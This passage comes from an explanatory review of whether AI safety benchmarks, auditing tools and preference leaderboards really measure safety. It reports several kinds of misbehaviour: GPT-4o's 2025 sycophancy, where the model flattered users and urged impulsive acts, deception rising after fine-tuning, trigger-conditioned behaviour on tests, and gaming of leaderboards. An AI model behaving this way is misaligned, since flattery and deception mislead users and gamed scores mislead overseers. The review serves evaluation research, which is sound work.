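The separation is the first link in what the paper calls a validity chain. The second is that a score should depend more on the model under test than on the auditor or judge. Over all the runs, the model did explain the most variance, but abliteration could have produced much of its share, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for each group. Among abliterated models, partial η² was 0.77 for the model and about 0.4 for both the auditor and the judge. Among safe models, it was 0.86 for the model, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. The model still has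 the largest effect, but someone comparing two safe models has good reason to worry about the choice of auditor. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the safe models' scores almost disappeared.

The evidence for the third link, stability across runs, is weaker than it looks. For safe models, the typical distance from the ten-run average fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. But those nine runs were among the ten being averaged, so if the subsets contained no repeats, the distance would shrink by about this much for any ten runs, however noisy. With ten fresh runs, the typical error would be nearly three points for a single scenario and smaller for an average over many scenarios.

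A validity chain is only useful if some scores fail it. The researchers also applied it to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that rates conversations on 38 dimensions. Its "concerning" rating passed, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. Its rating for unprompted bizarre behaviour had AUROCs of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three model sizes, even though the model under test explained far more of the rating's variance than the auditor or judge did. This rating seems to have responded to model size instead of safety. The "admirable" rating responded to abliteration, but it failed the second link because it depended at least as much on the judge as on the model.

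Most of the 38 ratings were no use for this comparison. Thirteen never registered anything, and eight registered something in fewer than 5% of conversations. Three more, including the one for over-refusal, registered more often but barely differed between safe and abliterated models or between large and small ones. Of the remaining 14, ten differed between safe and abliterated models, and six of those also differed by model size.

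*When No Benchmark Exists* treats passing as evidence of instrumental validity, meaning that a score responds to a known contrast, reflects mainly the model under test and is stable. Construct validity here would mean that the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services. Establishing it requires people who know those services to judge whether the scenarios cover the right risks.

### Whether artificial bad models resemble real ones

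A plain refusal rate would almost certainly pass the abliteration test too, because abliteration removes refusals. But a refusal rate can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything. A metric can therefore separate safe models from abliterated ones perfectly and still miss an important kind of bad model. The test would expose this weakness if the unsafe group included a model that refuses every request.

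The abliterated models in the SimpleAudit study were public releases that anyone could download, so they are the right test for someone worried about people stripping the safeguards from open models. But they poorly represent a model that refuses obvious requests while giving subtly dangerous medical advice, or one that behaves well only when it detects a test. The paper acknowledges that its contrast covers differences in trained refusal, not all unsafe behaviour.

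Training was slow with the reward model whose scores had been squeezed together, which shows that accuracy can fail to identify a bad reward model. This result does not show how often that happens, because nobody would build such a model for actual use. Other researchers had released RRM-32B for use, so its failure is better evidence of a practical problem, but it is a single case. The 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for training give a better idea of how often accuracy misleads, though they too come from one laboratory and one policy.

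Failing a known-groups test is usually more informative than passing one. If a metric can't separate a model from a copy with its safeguards removed, it is unlikely to detect a subtler difference in the same property. But the groups must differ in the property the metric is meant to measure. Petri's rating for bizarre behaviour may be a good measure even if it can't separate an abliterated model from the original, because there is no particular reason to expect an abliterated model to behave bizarrely.

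A metric that can tell extreme models apart may still be unable to rank the models a buyer would compare. SimpleAudit scored two ordinary model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis was ahead by 14.2 points at 4 billion parameters and by 6.0 at 27 billion, but its 0.8-point lead at 1 billion was within the variation between runs.

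## Surveys of safety benchmarks and their scores

A known-groups test examines one metric at a time. Reviews cover hundreds of published benchmarks, but they mostly record how researchers designed each one, not whether its scores separate good models from bad ones. Analyses of many models' scores are more informative about this, because they show which benchmarks rank models similarly and which mainly measure something other than safety.

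### How researchers design benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. For each paper, an expert answered a standard list of questions about what its researchers wanted to measure and about their tasks, scoring and claims.

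A second expert repeated the work for 46 papers. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two experts gave the same answer 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are rough.

Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Around 39% took at least some of their questions from easily available datasets. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

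*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, first posted in January 2026, covers 210 safety benchmarks. The reviewers searched conference papers and preprints for terms such as "red teaming" and "bias", then coded benchmarks in batches until no new patterns appeared. They reached that point after 160 benchmarks and coded another 50 to make sure. One reviewer coded each benchmark and another checked the result. This method is good for finding kinds of flaws but less suited to measuring how common they are, and the reviewers call their counts indicative.

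Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that their designers defined in advance, and 166 (79%) rely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. About two-thirds test only single exchanges. Just 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Pass-or-fail rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. To account for this, the reviewers multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat's real conversations. The table applies their formula to Claude 3 Haiku. (Their published results for violence and sexual content don't match the formula, so the last column recalculates all four.)

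| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The model has its lowest refusal rate on violence, but the requests it doesn't refuse include about six times as many for sexual content as for violence. The formula counts every request the model doesn't refuse as a failure, which overstates the harm if the model often answers without helping.

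A benchmark with a design flaw can still give a correct score. If two models' pass rates on 1,000 prompts differ by 30 percentage points, their ranking is reliable even if nobody calculated a confidence interval. GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its designers didn't analyse the models' errors or keep back a secret set of questions, and models have probably seen some of the questions in training. Bean and colleagues still consider it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, though not for logical reasoning in general.

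### Finding the traits behind the scores

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If there is only one trait, and every benchmark has the same mean and spread after rescaling, then

score on benchmark j = λⱼ × trait + a part specific to benchmark j

The loading λⱼ is the correlation between the trait and benchmark j. The correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72. If the second benchmark instead rewarded the opposite behaviour, its loading would be −0.8 and the predicted correlation would be −0.72. If no set of loadings comes close to reproducing the observed correlations, the analyst adds another trait. These traits, called factors, are patterns in one collection of models and tests, and the analyst chooses their names.

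Item response theory works with individual questions, or items, instead of total scores. A common version is

P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take an item with b = 0. If a = 2, a model with θ = 1 passes 88% of the time and one with θ = −1 passes 12% of the time. If a = 0.2, those figures are 55% and 45%, so the item reveals very little. Models can do better on one item than another because the second is harder or because it depends on a different ability. Fitting difficulty and discrimination first helps an analyst tell these explanations apart.

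### What happens when safety scores are averaged

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used both methods on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They collected answers from 192 models, 169 of which had complete answers on all eight benchmarks. They ran a factor analysis on the estimated abilities of the 134 models with a valid score on every item. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while a three-factor model explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

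Some of the benchmarks are close to duplicates. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot test found almost no such trade-off across developers. The results may differ because the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard are harder to tell from harmful ones.

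An average across benchmarks of harmful and harmless requests depends heavily on how many of each kind it includes. Suppose a suite has three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, and a developer releases a stricter version of a model.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (three benchmarks) | 70% | 90% |
| Harmless requests answered (one benchmark) | 90% | 50% |
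| Average of the four benchmarks | 75% | 80% |
| Average with the two behaviours weighted equally | 80% | 70% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The average of the four benchmarks rises even though the new version is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection is more lopsided, with five benchmarks of harmful requests and one of over-refusal. They point out that any combined score involves a choice about how much each behaviour matters. This is also true of an unweighted average, in which each behaviour counts in proportion to the number of benchmarks that measure it.

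Models with similar scores can also differ on many individual items. Of the 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in ability on every benchmark for a 40-item test to separate them. Yet the models in these pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this difference is noise, because a model doesn't always repeat its answers.

The pattern of a model's answers can reveal unusual behavior on only part of a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible, but only in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The models' estimated abilities barely changed. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, flagged 90% of the weakest-category runs and 97% of the trigger-phrase runs, at a threshold that also flags 10% of unaltered models. It flagged only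 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because those answers resemble an ordinary strict model's. The models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would catch a model trained to evade it.

### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

In their October 2026 audit, Stewart and colleagues found that three abilities predict HarmBench results better than one. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best statistical model with one ability gave the hidden results an average probability of 72% (a geometric mean). One with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside scenarios and copyright gave them 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data.

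Much of that advantage seems to come from copyright. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared one ability with two, the average probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. The improvement again appeared in every split, so direct and scenario requests probably differ a little. But a single score for those two would lose much less information.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright stands apart because these items depend mostly on memorisation. That is plausible, though they didn't measure memorisation. If they are right, a developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by training on less copyrighted text, without making the model more likely to refuse a request for a weapon.

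Mixing the behaviours can also distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, they found 13 of the 398 items that one company's models still passed more often. When they matched the models on each of the three abilities separately, only one such item remained. Most of the apparent company differences may therefore have come from matching on a blend of abilities. But the three ability scores were estimated from the same items, so matching on them could have removed some real differences. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones.

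All these results depend on how HELM Safety scores HarmBench. Two language models judge each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the maximum score. Scoring with HarmBench's original classifier might produce a different structure.

### One rate for many kinds of misalignment

Fine-tuning a model means training it further, usually on a small dataset. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on something narrow. In the first demonstration, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Most later studies have used a judge to assess a model's answers to a short list of open-ended questions, and have reported a single rate, the share of answers the judge considers misaligned.

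Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared this rate with a more detailed measurement. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They calculated the usual rate from Betley and colleagues' eight questions, then used 3,202 other prompts to measure eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They excluded prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they calculated

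shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a shift of 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time.

The single rate tracked the overall amount of change well. Its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84, and a longer, 56-question version reached 0.90. Someone who only wants to know which fine-tuned models changed most could reasonably use the single rate.

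The rate was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68% had shifts in at least one behaviour that differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference within a pair was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test prompts would produce. Where the largest difference exceeded 0.20, it was in deception in 63% of pairs and in discrimination in 21%. The rate explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% in deception.

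The problem occurs mostly at low rates. For 1,317 pairs to tie, at least 27 of the fine-tuned models must share one rate, probably zero. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 but a shift in discrimination of 0.18. One dataset of wrong mathematics also gave a rate of 0.00, with a shift in deception of 0.31. The behaviours looked much more alike among the few models with rates near 0.5.

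Models already behaved deceptively on 46% to 70% of the deception prompts before fine-tuning, so a deception shift of 0.31 corresponds to an increase of only about 9 to 17 percentage points. The shifts measure a change from before fine-tuning, but the usual rate describes only the fine-tuned model, because Domingues and colleagues didn't ask the original models Betley's questions. They also fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences between models with equal rates could disappear if someone repeated the training.

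### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general knowledge and reasoning and put the scores on a common scale. They then combined them into a capability score using the first principal component, the weighted sum that spreads the models out most. This score accounted for 71% of the variance in the test scores. Finally, they calculated its rank correlation with each safety score, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

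| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Three types of attack on HarmBench requests | Resisting attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
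| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. The strongest models in the study are now far out of date, so the exact correlations are mainly of historical interest.

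They also found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, compared with 0.20 for a calibration error similar to ECE. They therefore recommended calibration error for comparing models. Calibration error doesn't improve just because a model gets more answers right, but it ignores resolution. Reporting the terms of the Brier score separately, alongside accuracy, avoids both problems.

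Capability can improve safety, which is an objection to the argument about safetywashing. A model that knows more may well repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA is correctly measuring an improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this for some safety properties, but reply that capability also makes misuse more dangerous, as the WMDP results suggest, so the overall risk may not fall. They add that if a property improves whenever models get bigger, safety researchers should probably work on something else.

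Both replies are reasonable, but they concern overall risk and research priorities, not whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. A high correlation with capability doesn't settle that question, but it does make a higher score on its own weak evidence that a developer's safety work succeeded, because a more capable model would probably have scored higher anyway. Comparing models of similar capability would be more informative.

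### What researchers have found since

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores either hardly varied or depended too much on the format of the answers. They grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

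Capability benchmarks in the same group usually correlated with one another, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Some pairs of benchmarks for refusal, for bias or for detecting unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks in their own group, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship with capability was negative. These results support Ren and colleagues' broad conclusion with newer models, and the main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

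Scores on the bias benchmark BBQ can depend on reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The same check kept OR-Bench clearly in the over-refusal group, so the check doesn't reclassify every safety benchmark as a test of capability.

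Weak correlations within a group don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Two tests labelled "bias" might each measure a different kind of bias well. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. In such cases the mistake is to treat one test as a substitute for another, or to assume that the shared label refers to a single property.

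The way researchers score a benchmark also affects which other benchmarks produce similar rankings. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

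The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found group the benchmarks exactly by scoring method, which raises doubt about whether the factors are real. All four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness group use language models as judges. The two in the contextual-harm group are the only ones that search answers for set phrases. The two in the truthfulness group use a classifier and an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The refusal-strictness factor is probably real, because the use of language-model judges doesn't easily explain why scores on OR-Bench-Hard move in the opposite direction to scores on the other refusal benchmarks. The other two factors could partly reflect the scoring. Rescoring the same answers with a single judge would show how much of the three-way split remains.

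## Win rates and preference leaderboards

Most safety benchmarks score each model separately, but preference leaderboards rank models by having people or judge models choose between their answers. The best known is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where a user types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Such a ranking may not reliably measure what voters prefer. Even if it does, it could be a poor guide to which models give true and safe answers, because voters may not prefer those answers.

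### From votes to ratings

A plain average of win rates would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each model i a skill number θᵢ and assumes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The fitted skills are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert them to the scale used for chess ratings, on which

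P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

where the gap is i's rating minus j's. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, so voters should prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. A lead of 17 points gives 52%. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, the top model would beat the bottom one in only about 61% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 78 points.

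Predicted win rates depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating changes no prediction. If every model developed the same fault and voters minded it equally in all of them, the ratings would stay the same. Voters do notice bad answers. In the sample that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed, 17.0% of Arena votes were "both are bad".

The formula also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 4 to 1, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

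### Three models in a cycle

Suppose voters fall into three equal groups, which rank three models as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, Bradley-Terry gives all three models the same skill and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Three copies of a single model would get the same ratings, although every voter in this example has a clear favourite. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a similar mixture of consistent orderings may explain why a language model's own preferences are sometimes cyclic.

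Cycles this strong seem to be rare on real leaderboards. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested four trios of models and found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, compared with 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts left no cycles among 20 models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found more cyclic structure in Arena's human votes than chance would produce. But *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that allow for cycles predict new Arena votes hardly any better than methods that don't.

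Win rates are harder to interpret when the two models are related. Using 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. They attribute the gap to related models giving similar answers, so that the few remaining differences decide the vote more consistently. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one.

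A single number can also put the wrong model first even when the preferences contain no cycle. In a case adapted from Xing, A beats both B and C in 60% of votes, and B beats C in 88%. If all pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks B first, even though A beats it head-to-head, because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%.

### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. On a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved from second place to first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (May 2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and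 Karimi repeated the exercise and also tried reversing votes.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Removals needed (Huang) | Removals needed (Oyarhoseini) | Reversals needed (Oyarhoseini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

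Both teams used approximate searches and then recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. Their counts are therefore upper limits, so 18 and 179 can both be right for WebDev Arena.

These results are less alarming than they sound, because the searches pick the most damaging votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes hardly affected the overall order. The top two models can also be too close for their order to mean much. When the researchers required the lower model to finish ahead by more than the approximate confidence intervals, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top NBA team. The fragility matters most when someone has a motive to cheat. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million significantly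 changed Chatbot Arena's top rankings.

MT-Bench was the most robust of the language-model leaderboards. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its expert judges and its 80 carefully designed questions. The expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because a version with a language-model judge was also fairly robust (40 of 2,400 votes). MT-Bench compares only six models in this data, so larger gaps between models ranked next to each other may explain much of the difference.

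Retiring one model can change the ranks of many others. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its votes (6.2% of the total) from the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. But the rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's τ) fell by only 0.03.

Arena has since changed its calculations, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to frequently compared models, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September 2025 it began discarding votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

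### Publishing the best of many attempts

A rating can also be too high because a developer chose which result to publish. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, so a developer could release the variant with the highest rating without publishing the other results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, between January and March 2025.

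Submitting several variants and keeping the highest rating helps a developer even if all the variants are equally good, because every rating includes some luck and the highest one usually had the most. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 10 identical models will score about 15 points too high on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer with many attempts can exploit noise of this size.

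Estimates vary for how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a result close to Arena's. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. Fresh votes after release would remove this error.

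Collecting fresh votes doesn't remove the advantage of choosing a variant that voters actually prefer. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates on the developer's internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but whether it is one depends on what voters reward. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

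*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of the researchers behind it work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address unpublished scores. Under its current policy, Arena still lets developers test multiple private variants and reports the results only to the developer. But it marks a new model's rating as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release.

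### Style, length and correctness

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (September 2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues studied what language-model judges reward on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark on which giving the same reply to every prompt later won 83% of comparisons. They asked four judges to give each answer an overall verdict and a separate verdict on each of five criteria, then compared the resulting scores across models.

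| Criterion | Average correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Safety scores were nearly identical for most models, perhaps because the benchmark's questions mostly test problem-solving and specialist knowledge and so may have given models few chances to be unsafe. The correlations with style don't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that likes an answer for other reasons may also praise its style. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers edited the top model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the score by 96% and shortening the answers cut it by 63%, but adding an important factual error to each answer cut it by only 13%.

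Style affects human voters too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the corrected version is

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + γ × (Lᵢ − Lⱼ) / (Lᵢ + Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the length of i's answer and γ, estimated from the votes, measures how much voters favour longer answers. The skills θ then describe how models would compare if their answers were equally long. The full version also includes headings, bold text and lists. With these corrections, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had the largest effect.

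Correcting for length could go too far, because a longer answer may win by including a useful explanation, and votes alone don't show whether voters preferred the explanation or the length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) give the same warning about their correction for emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

In August 2025, Arena went back to plain Bradley-Terry for its search leaderboard after finding that style affected search votes differently. In May 2026, it added corrections for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Users tended to prefer the answer on the left, and they tended to prefer models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and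 formatting.

Corrected ratings still measure preference. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' Chatbot Arena ratings with their results on two collections of tests, and found correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, so human votes contained some information about ability. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a language model as the judge, had lower correlations of 0.40 and 0.51, but eight models are too few to conclude much from the difference.

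A model's win rate can also rise without any gain in measured knowledge. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70% increased the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard's questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that a language model judged the answers instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would raise an Arena rating.

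### What a preference is evidence of

Xing distinguishes between comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good and those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If one medical answer contains a dangerous error that most readers miss, the vote may split almost evenly, and Bradley-Terry will give the answers nearly equal scores. More votes from the same readers would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Voters may also reward flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

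Many requests have no answer key. Someone who wants a wedding toast or a clearer explanation of a mortgage is often the best judge of which answer helps, and a multiple-choice test can't measure that. People also bring their own questions to Arena, so the test can change as they find new uses for models. In 2025 the operator, then called LMArena, argued that it is good when testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable for ordinary writing and conversation if the voters resemble a product's users, but they may not. Singh and colleagues note that one release of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

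In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to track failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

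## Records from released systems

After a released AI system misbehaves, its developer sometimes publishes an account of the tests the system had passed. OpenAI did this in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, both in unusual detail. Their accounts help establish whether the headline metrics showed any sign of the problem. But several of these metrics didn't cover the behaviour, so it would be unfair to say they missed it.

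### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

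Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), asked expert staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the update |
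| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. The offline evaluations didn't reveal the problem because they didn't measure it. OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

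The A/B test is a better example of an insensitive metric. People often vote for answers that flatter them, so approval can rise because a model has become more helpful or because it has become more agreeable. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, so OpenAI was testing the model partly on the kind of feedback it had just trained the model to get. It could expect a good result whether or not the model had become more helpful. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

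A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called that decision "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

Whether the testers' misgivings deserved more weight depends on how often testers have misgivings about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have vague misgivings about 90% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones. A misgiving would then raise the chance that an update is bad only from 10% to 17%, and blocking every such update would stop five good ones for each bad one. Even evidence this weak could justify spending a few days finding out what felt off.

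OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone if necessary, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase in which users could give direct feedback.

### Tests that models have outgrown

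A metric can also stop being informative because models get too good at it. Developers use some capability tests to rule out a danger. For example, if a model can't complete short research tasks, it presumably can't replace a researcher. Passing such a test doesn't show that the model could do the job, because the job involves much more than short tasks. So once models pass, the test is no longer much evidence of whether they could replace a researcher.

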